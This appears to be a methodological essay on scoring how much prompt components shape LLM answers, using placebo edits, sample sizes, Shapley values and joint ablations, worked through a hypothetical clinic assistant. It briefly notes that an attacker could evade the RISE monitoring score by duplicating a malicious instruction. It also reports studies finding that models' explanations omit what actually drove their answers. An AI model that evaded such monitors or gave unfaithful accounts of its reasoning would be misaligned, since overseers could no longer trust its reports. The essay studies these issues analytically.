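Setting the temperature to 0, where a model still allows it, removes most of the variation between repeat runs but doesn't remove noise from differences in wording.

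Sampling at temperature 0 exaggerates small changes in probability near a tie and hides larger changes that leave the most likely token the same. Suppose the clinic assistant's advice depends on one token, "avoid" or "take", and a harmless rewording of the prompt lowers the probability of "avoid" from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 1, the share of answers that advise against ibuprofen falls by 10 percentage points. At temperature 0, it falls from 100% to zero, because the model always picks the more likely token. Now suppose that removing a component lowers the probability of "avoid" from 0.95 to 0.60. The share falls by 35 points at temperature 1 but doesn't change at temperature 0.

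If repeat runs almost never differ, the noise floor is close to zero, and every change in the answer that a rewording causes counts as an effect. Nicholson found that at temperature 0, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when its wording varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. The study is small, and it compares words rather than meanings, so many of the differences probably don't change the meaning. But an investigator who looked only at repeat runs would have missed more than half of the variation.

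Joshi and colleagues argue that testing a model with a single answer at temperature 0 is misleading in general because it hides rare failures. They seem right about importance scores, though a repeatable answer is useful for debugging.

### How much wording matters

*When Format Changes Meaning* (Kang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested edits that leave a question's meaning unchanged. Each question was written in eight formats that differed only in spacing and in the capitalization of labels such as "Question". With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers varied across the formats for 5–7% of the questions in three sets of short questions, and for 13% of mathematical word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers varied for 9–10% of the short questions and 75% of the word problems. Both models date from 2024, and larger models were generally more consistent, so current ones may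 do better. The study relied on temperature 0 to remove randomness, so some of the inconsistency may also come from numerical variation between runs.

They also gave one of the question sets to three people, with a control in which the same format appeared eight times. Two people were almost perfectly consistent. The third changed at least one answer on 16.3% of the questions when the format varied and on 23.8% when it stayed the same. The repeat runs were enough to reject sensitivity to format as the explanation for this person's changes.

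Kang and colleagues also found that no kind of formatting change was consistently the most disruptive. The ranking of the three changes in one setting was only weakly correlated with their ranking in another, with average correlations of 0.14 to 0.18. So an investigator can't measure the effect of harmless edits once and reuse the figure, but needs to run placebos for each prompt.

Liu and Chu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* that language models spread similar inputs apart internally, whereas smaller neural networks tend to group them together. As a result, two prompts with the same meaning can produce quite different next-token probabilities.

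Jiang and colleagues point out that deleting a word also moves every later token to a new position. Ablation by deletion therefore changes the prompt's layout as well as its content, and repeat runs can't separate the two effects.

### The case for placebo edits

Yang and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference. An investigator wants to know the effect of a variable, such as the patient's gender, but can only change it by editing the text. The edit is a compound treatment because it changes the wording along with the variable. Repeat runs keep the wording fixed, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of wording alone.

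The best evidence that this matters comes from their reanalysis of MedPerturb, a set of 100 descriptions of patients. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes/no questions about each patient, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The researchers swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or added colourful language. These four kinds of edit, three questions and two models give 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the answers changed significantly more than in repeat runs. Only two of those 14 also showed a significantly larger change than a paraphrase of similar size produced, and both involved colourful language and the smaller model.

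The better baseline explains only part of the drop from 14 to two. The repeat-run test used ten sampled answers to each prompt. The paraphrase test addressed a more demanding question, and two of its five measures came from token probabilities and the other three from a majority vote over three answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but don't estimate how much each difference contributed.

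The evidence that placebos must match the ablation in size is convincing. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed the smaller model's answer to the question about managing at home for 6% of patients, while paraphrasing 60% changed it for 14%. A mismatch in size can produce an apparent effect. Adding expressions of uncertainty changed answers to that question 12 percentage points more often than adding one fixed, irrelevant sentence, but no more often than a paraphrase of similar size.

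*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows how a placebo can overturn a result. The study put a list of French–English word pairs in front of English test questions for a small model trained only on French. This seemed to raise its scores by 5–9 points, which suggested that the model was using the translations. Part of the gain came from a change in the answer template. With the template held fixed, the real list added 2.33 points and a placebo list of random, unrelated entries added 2.60, so the remaining gain did not depend on the translations.

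Strong effects easily pass a comparison with a placebo baseline. To check that the baseline wasn't too strict for anything to pass, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than under paraphrasing.

Most of these tests compare only the size of a change and ignore its direction, so they can miss weak but consistent effects. In another reanalysis, of 70 scenarios about decisions such as loans, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yang and colleagues report that this effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing. But paraphrases presumably push the answer up about as often as down, so an average shift of that size in one direction may well be real even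 if single paraphrases move the answer just as far. They also ran some tests of direction, with mixed results. Across 4,472 biographies, changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, although it flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. In decisions about pain treatment, they found no bias against Black or Asian patients that was distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing.

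Some placebos aren't harmless. In one paraphrase from Yang and colleagues, a patient's question "Should I be worried?!" becomes whether to "consider this urgent". For a model deciding whether someone needs to see a doctor, that could be a real change. Such changes inflate the placebo baseline, so a component whose score doesn't exceed it may still matter.

### One person, two spellings

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm make sensitivity to wording part of the test itself. They start with two questions about the statistician Ronald Fisher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each of them 168,700 times. It said yes to the one about "RA Fisher" about 87.0% of the time and to the one about "R.A. Fisher" about 94.8% of the time. (They compared the rates with Fisher's exact test, which he devised.)

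The full stops may not have caused this. The introduction gives both questions as "Was he great?", so that only the name differs, but the caption of the figure that reports the two rates ends the second question with "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, the comparison mixes two edits, and the second is arguably not harmless, since one can be a great statistician without being a great man. The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. In a later demonstration that changed only the full stops, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, and a test on 100 open-ended answers to each version still reported a difference far too often.

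Their remedy replaces the question "does the edited prompt differ from the original?" with "does it differ from every harmless version of the original?" It works as follows:

1. The user defines a set of rewordings that shouldn't matter.
2. The investigator draws m of them and samples r answers to each, which gives the estimated yes-rates p̂₁ … p̂ₘ.
3. The investigator samples r answers to the edited prompt, which gives p̂′.
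4. The test statistic is the distance to the nearest harmless rewording: T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.
5. The edit counts as a real change if T exceeds a threshold ε.

The threshold and the number of rewordings depend on each other. Assume that the true yes-rates of harmless rewordings are spread evenly between a and b. If the edited prompt is harmless too, the chance that all m rewordings miss its rate by more than ε is at most

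(1 − ε/(b − a))ᵐ

With rates between 0.4 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.02 and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, this requires 22 rewordings. The formula treats the rates as known, but they are estimates, so r must also be large. The guarantee holds only if r grows faster than m².

Acharyya and colleagues tried this on Fisher with a set of rewordings that varied his title, the form of his name and phrases such as "worked as a". The test then rarely flagged the full stops. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and it detected "eugenicist" more easily. But the experiment took about 20 million answers, and the false-alarm guarantee held only for budgets of at least two million. The answers cost around $200 with this small model, but few people could afford that many from a leading commercial model.

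The test also works only for yes/no answers, because it describes each prompt by a single rate. A judge can convert some other answers to yes/no, for example by sorting the clinic assistant's answers into those that allow ibuprofen and those that don't. For open-ended answers, the researchers expect to need a very different method.

Using more rewordings makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the assistant allows ibuprofen in 10% of its answers to each harmless rewording and 20% of its answers to the edited prompt. The investigator samples 200 answers to each prompt and uses a threshold of 0.05. The test detects the change about nine times in ten with one rewording, but only about six times in ten with twenty, because one of the twenty estimates is likely to be close to 20% by chance.

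Collecting more answers would solve that problem, but it wouldn't correct a bad choice of rewordings. If one rewording of the clinic prompt accidentally omits "poor" before "kidney function", the assistant may allow ibuprofen in response to that version too. Removing the whole reading then looks harmless, because one close match is enough for the test. Comparing the ablation with the average placebo, as Yang and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

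### How many answers are enough?

The 168,700 answers to each question about Fisher were far more than the comparison needed. To separate two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers per prompt is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For 0.870 and 0.948 the formula gives about 210 answers per query. (Fisher's exact test is a little more cautious and needs nearer 240.)

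| Rates to separate | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 79 |
| 0.870 and 0.948 | 210 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 291 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 1,091 |

If a placebo changes the advice in 20% of answers and an ablation does so in 40%, about 79 answers to each prompt are enough to detect the difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Testing all four components of the clinic prompt with a Bonferroni correction raises it from 79 to about 112. An imperfect judge also raises it, because its mistakes bring the two observed rates closer together. The error rates of the GPT-5.4 judge in the section on judges would raise it from 79 to about 128.

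These figures cover sampling noise only. A thousand answers to one placebo give a precise estimate of that placebo's effect but hardly any information about other harmless edits. Suppose the rates for harmless edits average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Estimating that average from 1,000 answers to a single placebo gives a standard error of about 5.1 points, while using 50 answers to each of 20 placebos reduces it to about 1.5 points. An investigator who can collect only a fixed number of answers should therefore spread them over more placebos rather than collect more answers to each one.

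If a component doesn't matter, ablating it is like making one more placebo edit, so the chance that it produces a bigger shift than all k placebos is 1/(k + 1). Reaching the usual 5% level therefore takes at least 19 placebos.

### Who decides which edits are harmless?

No statistical test can decide what should count as noise. Rauba and colleagues leave it to the user to specify which changes should affect the answer, and Acharyya and colleagues let the user define the set of rewordings. The choice can be debatable. For example, Acharyya and colleagues' own set includes versions that call Fisher "Professor", although a title might reasonably affect whether someone seems great.

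The patient's name is the hardest edit to classify in the clinic example. Rauba and colleagues treat a new name as a control edit, which makes sense in a study of whether a model follows medical guidelines. But names often suggest a person's sex or ethnicity. If the control edits include new names and the assistant treats some names worse than others, the bias raises the noise floor instead of showing up as an effect. An audit for discrimination therefore has to treat the name as a target.

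People can also choose placebos to get the answer they want. A company that wants to show its assistant ignores patients' names has a reason to pick drastic placebos, and a critic has a reason to pick tiny ones. For the clinic, a doctor should approve the list before anyone samples an answer, and the investigator should publish it. If a placebo turns out to change the advice, it has to stay in, because dropping it for that reason would remove the sensitivity the placebos are there to measure. The investigator can still report the result with and without the doubtful placebos.

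### Calibrating the clinic assistant's scores

Suppose the investigator wants to know whether the role line and the kidney reading affect the advice. Each is about twelve tokens long, and they are close together near the top of the prompt. A judge labels each answer by whether it allows ibuprofen.

1. **Repeat runs.** The investigator samples two batches of 200 answers to the unchanged prompt. If the batches differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the set-up, and it needs fixing first.
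2. **Placebo edits.** The investigator writes 20 edits that the doctor has approved, each changing about twelve tokens near the top. Some reword a line, and others insert a sentence about the clinic's opening hours. Each gets 20 answers.
3. **Target ablations.** The investigator removes each component in ten ways, for instance by deleting it or by replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length, and samples 20 answers to each version. Using several versions keeps the quirks of one wording from deciding the result.
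4. **Comparison with both baselines.** The investigator subtracts the repeat-run rate and the placebo rate from each ablation's rate, and gives an interval for both differences.

The calls for all these prompts go out in random order, 1,200 in total. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Prompt | Answers | Share that allow ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, first batch | 200 | 5% |
| Unchanged, second batch | 200 | 6% |
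| Placebo edits | 400 | 11% |
| Role line removed | 200 | 13% |
| Kidney reading removed | 200 | 98% |

To get the intervals, the investigator can use a bootstrap. It draws edits at random from the list, with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It is important to redraw whole edits and not just single answers, because otherwise the interval leaves out the variation between wordings. If the rates vary between edits by about 8 points for the placebos and the role line, and by about 3 for the kidney reading, the results are roughly these:

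| Component | Effect relative to repeat runs | Effect relative to placebos |
|---|---|---|
| Role line | 7.5 points (2 to 13) | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Kidney reading | 92.5 points (90 to 95) | 87 points (83 to 91) |

The kidney reading is well above both baselines. Removing the role line changes the answers, since its first interval excludes zero, but harmless edits of the same size change them nearly as much. Reporting only the first column would attribute to the role line an effect that may have little to do with its content. The second interval still allows for an effect of up to 8 points, so the investigator can't call the line irrelevant either. The investigator would need more placebos and more versions of the ablation to narrow that interval.

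If the placebos raise the rate about as often as they lower it, their average will be close to the rate without any edit and won't show how far each one moves the answers. The investigator should then also compare the sizes of the individual shifts, using the same number of answers for every edit, because small samples produce larger shifts by chance.

Neither baseline corrects for a poor measure. With embedding distance instead of the judge's labels, the formatting instruction would probably have scored above both baselines too.

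## When does a shift show that a component mattered?

If removing the kidney reading changes the clinic assistant's advice far more often than repeat runs or placebo edits do, then the edit changed the answers. A hidden third factor can't explain the link, because the investigator made the edit and sent the prompts in random order. Such a factor could explain a link in many other studies, as smoking explains why people who carry lighters get more lung cancer.

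Saying that the component's content caused the change is a further step, and saying that the model relied on that content to reach its answer is a bigger one. Researchers disagree about how much these distinctions matter. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that removal is the right test, because trust depends on whether the output would change if a cited document were unavailable. Zhou and colleagues also use removal, but claim only that it measures "dependence, not internal reliance".

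### What else the edit changes

Deleting a sentence shortens the prompt, moves everything after it and can leave broken grammar. Placebo edits show how much such side effects usually matter, but the particular gap that a component leaves can have a meaning of its own. Suppose the kidney reading is a line on a form, "Kidney function: poor". An investigator could ablate it in at least three ways:

| Edit | What the prompt then contains | Assistant's likely answer |
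|---|---|---|
| Delete the line | No mention of kidneys | Allows ibuprofen |
| Delete the word "poor" | A heading with nothing after it | Asks for the missing result |
| Replace "poor" with "normal" | A healthy result | Allows ibuprofen and mentions the healthy kidneys |

Each edit removes the bad result, but only two of them make the assistant allow ibuprofen, so the importance of the reading depends on what the investigator compares it with.

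A sentence can also do several things at once. If the line says "Kidney function: dangerously poor", deleting it removes both a fact and an alarming tone. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study this problem for human readers. Randomly assigning texts to readers rules out causes outside the text, but texts with factual errors may also be more inflammatory, so a simple comparison mixes the two effects. They define the isolated effect of an attribute as

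average of [ Y(attribute present, rest of text) − Y(attribute absent, same rest of text) ]

Y is the reader's response, and the average is over versions of the rest of the text. No description of the rest of a text is complete, and anything relevant it leaves out can bias the estimate. A richer description leaves out less but makes it harder to find comparable texts with and without the attribute.

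An investigator who writes the prompts can more easily separate the effect of the fact from that of the tone by testing four versions: the poor result in alarming words, the same result in neutral words, an alarming line without the result, and neither. If the result changes the advice even when stated in neutral words, the tone isn't needed to explain the change.

Separating an attribute from whatever usually comes with it isn't always worthwhile. *Text-Transport* (2023) deliberately estimates their combined effect. Its example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so an effect of optimism alone would be hard to interpret. If the clinic's laboratory always reports poor results in alarming words, the combined effect is the one patients will experience.

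### Two copies of a fact, and two facts that need each other

Suppose the poor kidney reading appears in both the laboratory results and a referral letter. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the advice, because the assistant still has the other. Each copy therefore gets a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both reverses the advice.

Now suppose one line gives the reading as "code K3" and another explains that K3 means poor kidney function. The assistant can't use either line without the other. Removing either one reverses the advice, so each gets credit for the whole change.

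To compare these cases, let v be the share of answers that advise against ibuprofen, and assume for simplicity that v is always 0 or 1. In one column, A and B are the two copies, and in the other, they are the code and its explanation.

| | Two copies | Code and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither | 0 | 0 |
| v with A only | 1 | 0 |
| v with B only | 1 | 0 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
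| Score of each when added alone | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½ | ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½ |

With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the two scores above it. It is one half in both columns, so the clinic can't use it to determine whether deleting one line would be harmless or would reverse the advice. A LIME-style linear fit to all four prompts, with equal weights and no penalty, also gives one half in both cases.

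Naudot and colleagues use the second pattern to prove that leave-one-out scores needn't sum to the total change. Each of the two components scores 1, for a total of 2, but the whole change is only 1. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an extreme example of the first pattern, a team of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. All the leave-one-out scores are zero because a clone can always do the missing agent's work.

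Such overlap is probably common in prompts that contain search results, because documents retrieved for the same query are likely to have overlapping content (*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, 2026).

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep in a prompt, and says that their symmetry "naturally handles" duplicates. Symmetry guarantees that copies get equal scores, but if the kidney reading appears ten times and any one copy is enough, each copy gets only 0.1. A rule that deletes every sentence scoring below 0.2 would then remove all ten, and the assistant would allow ibuprofen.

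### A defence of scoring only unique contributions

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that copies should get a score of zero, because crediting every copy would suggest that several independent sources supported an answer. Their method, RISE, scores a component by its conditional mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much the component reveals about the output that the rest of the prompt doesn't. RISE then divides each component's figure by the total for all components.

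Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks three people the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say that A should get most of the credit and B almost none. But their definition gives both zero, because each makes the other's advice redundant. They prove elsewhere in the paper that exact duplicates both get zero.

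That result also conflicts with another of their claims, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original components unchanged. If someone adds a copy of the kidney reading, the original's score falls to zero. Sengupta and colleagues want to use RISE to monitor prompts for malicious instructions, but an attacker could hide such an instruction from the score by writing it twice.

A score of unique contribution is still useful for checking whether a particular line is dispensable, but a low score doesn't show that the information in the line didn't matter.

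### Joint ablations

Removing components together solves the problem directly. For two components, the interaction is

v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two copies, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the code and its explanation. A negative interaction means that the components can substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they work together.

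The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. A prompt with four components has six pairs, but one with a hundred sentences has 4,950, and larger groups can interact as well. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reduces the number of tests needed by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It removes selected combinations of components and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to identify which interactions explain the results.

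*SPEX* gives the example of the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" usually sound negative, but together they make the sentence positive. Methods that score single words give each word positive credit, whereas *SPEX* identifies their combined effect. Across three datasets, it predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to about 20% better than methods that score components separately. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the combinations it found agreed with human annotations of the necessary sentences.

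This is good evidence that joint ablations can find interactions that scoring components one at a time misses. But at the paper's settings, an input with 1,000 components needs roughly 38,000 altered versions. The question-answering experiments also scored the original answer's probability, which most commercial models don't provide. An investigator who has only the output text can more realistically test a few suspicious pairs, such as two passages that state the same fact.

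Joint ablations don't help if the analysis ignores interactions. Wei and colleagues offer a version of their method for reasoning steps that also removes random pairs of steps, but it fits a linear formula with one weight per step, so it can't represent two steps that matter only together.

### Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination

Philosophers have long discussed these two patterns. Leave-one-out tests whether a component was necessary for the answer, given everything else in the prompt. One of David Hume's descriptions of a cause in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) expresses the same idea, that without the cause the effect "never had existed". David Lewis developed this into a detailed theory in *Causation* (1973), which counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of such dependences links them.

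The two copies of the kidney reading are a case of overdetermination, in which each of two factors would have been enough on its own to produce the outcome. In a standard example, two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither was necessary, but it seems absurd to say that neither killed him. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm intuitions about them.

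J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) combines necessity with sufficiency. A short circuit can't start a fire alone, but it can be a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient, along with flammable material nearby and no sprinkler. The code K3 fits this description well, because it isn't sufficient alone but the advice follows from the code and its explanation together. Mackie's full analysis also requires that no other sufficient set was present, so it still excludes the two copies. Richard Wright dropped that requirement in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). His test requires only that a factor was a necessary element of some sufficient set that was actually present, and both copies pass.

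Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach a similar result in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) by allowing other factors to change before testing for dependence. The laboratory result counts as a cause because the advice would depend on it if the referral letter were missing. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern use this approach to define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor.

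Each copy of the reading has a responsibility of 1/2, because the investigator must remove the other copy first. The code and its explanation each have a responsibility of 1, because the advice already depends on them. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't divide the total change among the components, so its values needn't add up to that total.

It seems most sensible for an importance analysis to report both the effect of removing the component from the full prompt and the effect of adding it when its possible substitutes are absent, rather than choose one theory of causation.

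### Dependence without use

An answer can clearly depend on a component that did not support it. Suppose the assistant starts every answer by greeting the patient by name. Deleting the name from the prompt removes the greeting every time. An embedding can register this as a consistent shift, well above both baselines, even though the name had nothing to do with the advice.

A model can also change its answer because it rejects a component. If the patient adds "I've read that ibuprofen is good for the kidneys", the assistant may start with a correction and give a much stronger warning. Removing the comment then produces a large shift. Someone who reads the score as a sign of trust would wrongly conclude that the assistant believed the patient. Zhou and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting information as influential only if the model gives the answer it supports.

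The reverse problem arises when a component supports an answer that the model would give anyway. If the patient writes that their doctor told them to avoid ibuprofen, removing this comment probably won't change the answer, because the kidney reading is still there. The assistant may still have used the comment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that they measured no change in the answer.

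The study examined 50 cases in which a trained model wrongly credited a piece of information with influencing its answer. In 48 of them, the model would have given the same answer without that information. These reports are wrong by the study's definition of influence, but the removal test can't rule out that the information played some part in how the model produced its answer.

A model's knowledge from training can act as another copy of a fact, which the investigator can't delete. Guo attributes 52% of an 18.9-point performance gap between a removal-based score and the best rival method to this knowledge, and 31% to overlap between documents. These percentages are unreliable, because the table in the thesis shows gaps of 16.8 and 29.1 points between the two methods.

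Wei and colleagues distinguish three kinds of causal claim about reasoning: claims about the model's internal processing, about the whole range of reasoning it might produce, and about one particular text. Removing text and comparing answers can support claims about behaviour, but it can't establish which internal process produced an answer. The claim "the model relied on the kidney reading" therefore needs more evidence if it is meant as a claim about internal processing.

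### From one prompt to many

A score from one prompt doesn't reliably predict the scores on others. If the patient asks about the clinic's opening hours, the kidney reading has no effect. If the notes also mention a stomach ulcer, the assistant may advise against ibuprofen with or without the reading. Supporting a claim that the assistant generally takes kidney function into account therefore requires testing many patients and questions.

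Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, estimate the effects of concepts across a set of multiple-choice questions, to check whether models' explanations mention what actually influenced them. A concept is a piece of information such as a job candidate's age or a patient's symptoms. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question and sorts them into categories, such as behaviour or identity.
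2. It rewrites the question so that a reader can't determine the concept's value, or so that the value is different.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times.
4. The effect of the concept is the average KL divergence between the answers to the rewritten versions and the answers to the original.

Fifty answers give a noisy estimate of a KL divergence, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions together. The model assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, although the direction may differ. This gives steadier estimates from fewer answers, but it also pulls unusual effects towards their category's average, so the score for one question partly reflects the others.

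The method was applied to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered "undetermined".

When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. This showed that the information mattered, apparently because it had made the models more cautious. Swapping the men's wealth showed which man the models treated worse. Both GPT models chose the man who asked for help more often when he was rich, and GPT-3.5 did so more than twice as often. Claude's answers hardly changed after either edit.

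The wealth concept had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o, far more than the 0.03 of the men's tasks, but GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned the tasks and never wealth. Wealth was a component that mattered without supporting the answer, because its main effect was to stop the model from choosing either man.

For medical exam questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should change. In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, and Claude must choose her long-term treatment. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

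The explanations do seem misleading about what Claude's answers depended on, but it is less clear why the mental status mattered. The original says that the woman is alert and oriented. Without this statement she might not be, which could be a reason to choose hospital treatment. So the effect may come partly from the edit leaving her mental status unknown.

Each dataset contributed only 30 questions, and the results were fairly stable with as few as 15. Matton and colleagues also report that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a case mentions both a disease and the drug that treats it, a reader can often infer one from the other, so removing only one may have little effect. They suggest changing several concepts at once, which is again a joint ablation.

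### Edits of different strength

The scores of two components are comparable only if the edits to them were similarly strong. Replacing "poor" with "slightly reduced" is a weaker test of the kidney reading than replacing it with "normal". A low score after the first edit could mean that kidney function has little effect on the model's answer, or just that the edit was too small to change the answer much.

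Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate edits on a scale from 0, where the edit doesn't interfere with the reasoning behind the original answer, to 3, where it clearly shifts support to another available answer. One person rated 96 edited questions and 96 edited pieces of written reasoning, and a second person's ratings of a subset agreed well with the first's.

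The cosine distance between the original and edited text was almost useless for predicting these ratings, with correlations of −0.10 for questions and −0.06 for reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.89 for both when it had the rating criteria and some examples. Le and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that a drastic change in meaning, such as calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat, may not affect the question. Dividing a semantic shift by the embedding distance of the edit therefore wouldn't make scores comparable.

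They then used Gemini to rate edits from an earlier study, in which another model had inserted a mistake into one reasoning step at a time. More than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, and for most of the models that had written the reasoning, fewer than 10% scored 3. A researcher who saw few answers change after such edits could wrongly conclude that models ignore their own reasoning.

Edits with the same rating still had different effects in different places. On one set of science questions, the strongest edits to the question changed Llama 3 8B's answer 84% of the time, but the strongest edits to the reasoning changed it only 29% of the time. Edits rated 0 often changed more than 20% of answers when made to the question, but hardly any when made to the reasoning. Le and colleagues conclude that one should compare models only under the same type of edit. The same caution seems right for components,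 so an investigator shouldn't rank a line of the clinic's prompt against a sentence of the assistant's reasoning. The exact percentages are uncertain because all the models tested were small and few of the edits to reasoning were rated 3.

Correcting importance scores by dividing them by these ratings would remove the difference that the scores are supposed to measure. Changing the kidney reading to "normal" gets a higher rating than changing the patient's name because kidney function is decisive for the question and the name is not. The ratings are more useful for interpreting low scores. The absence of a shift means little after a weak edit, but after a strong edit it suggests that the model overlooked the information, had another copy of it or already knew the answer.

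### When removal is enough

Most of these problems matter less to someone deciding what to include in a prompt. If the clinic wants to know whether it can leave the referral letter out of the assistant's prompt, it can remove the letter and see how the answers change. It doesn't need to know whether the effect comes from the letter's facts, tone or length, because removing the letter removes all three. Guo's argument is convincing for this purpose.

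If both copies of the kidney reading score zero, the clinic can delete either copy, but not both. It should score the remaining components again after each deletion.

Replacement edits can support stronger claims. Changing "poor" to "normal" keeps the line's length, position and grammar nearly the same, and lets us predict how the advice should change. If the advice matches the new value in each of many patients' records, side effects of the edit are unlikely to explain the change. Replacement can also show whether the assistant is agreeing with the patient or correcting them. If the patient's claim changes from "ibuprofen is safe for me" to "ibuprofen is dangerous for me" and the advice changes to match, the assistant is following the patient.

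A false replacement can test even information that the model learned in training, as in Abbas and colleagues' test with altered facts. But this only shows how the model responds to a false passage. The model may not have used the true passage, or it may rely more on its training when a passage looks wrong.

### Tests with planted causes

The best way to check an importance score is to plant a component whose effect is known. *CRoS* (2026) takes open-ended questions that the model answers correctly and adds hints that suggest wrong answers. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to give the suggested answer by chance. If it does give that answer, the hint is almost certainly the reason. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) puts a hint at the start of the model's reasoning and leaves the question unchanged, so any effect must come from the reasoning.

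Invented facts make the cause even clearer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains a model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same made-up symbol. The model can't have learned these symbols before, so a correct answer has to come from the planted documents. The training data also contains distractors, which have the same wording as the test questions but describe other functions, so a method that only matches wording will pick them. This benchmark tests the influence of training documents, but the same design would work for prompts.

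These studies use planted causes to examine models' explanations or training data, not to validate a semantic-shift score. Most papers on scoring prompts use a substitute for known causes. *MaxShapley* (2025) compares its scores with full Shapley values and with people's annotations of the relevant sources. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* calls the evaluation of open-ended answers "inherently ill-posed" because the true causes are unknown, and uses string similarity between the prompt and the answer as a rough reference. None of these substitutes is enough. Full Shapley values can't distinguish the case of the two copies from the case of the code and its explanation, so a method that agrees with them perfectly has the same weakness. Annotators and string matching identify where an answer could have come from, which may not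 be where the model got it.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by planting random words, and Abbas and colleagues tested leave-one-out on probabilities by planting false facts. In both tests, the scores did only slightly better than chance. These results are discouraging, but they aren't direct evidence about semantic shift, because TokenSHAP compared the answers' vocabulary and leave-one-out on probabilities doesn't compare new answers.

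Lin and colleagues had more success with known effects. They took real Amazon reviews and generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew how much each category contributed. Their method recovered the true effects. But the outcome was a number they had calculated from the text, which is much simpler than a change in the meaning of a model's answers. There still seems to be no convincing test of an embedding-based shift score against planted causes.

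The clinic could easily run such a test by inventing a medicine and putting its maximum dose in one sentence of the prompt, among irrelevant sentences. In a second version, two sentences would each state the dose. In a third, one sentence would give the dose as a code and another would explain the code. A good score should rank the sentence with the dose first in the first version. Joint ablations should identify both copies in the second version, and the code and its explanation in the third.

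The investigator would need to check that the assistant gives the planted dose, because models sometimes ignore what is in the prompt, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the puzzle that Zeng and colleagues used. A score that passes the test could still fail on ibuprofen, because the assistant can draw on its training to answer questions about ibuprofen but has only the prompt for the invented medicine.
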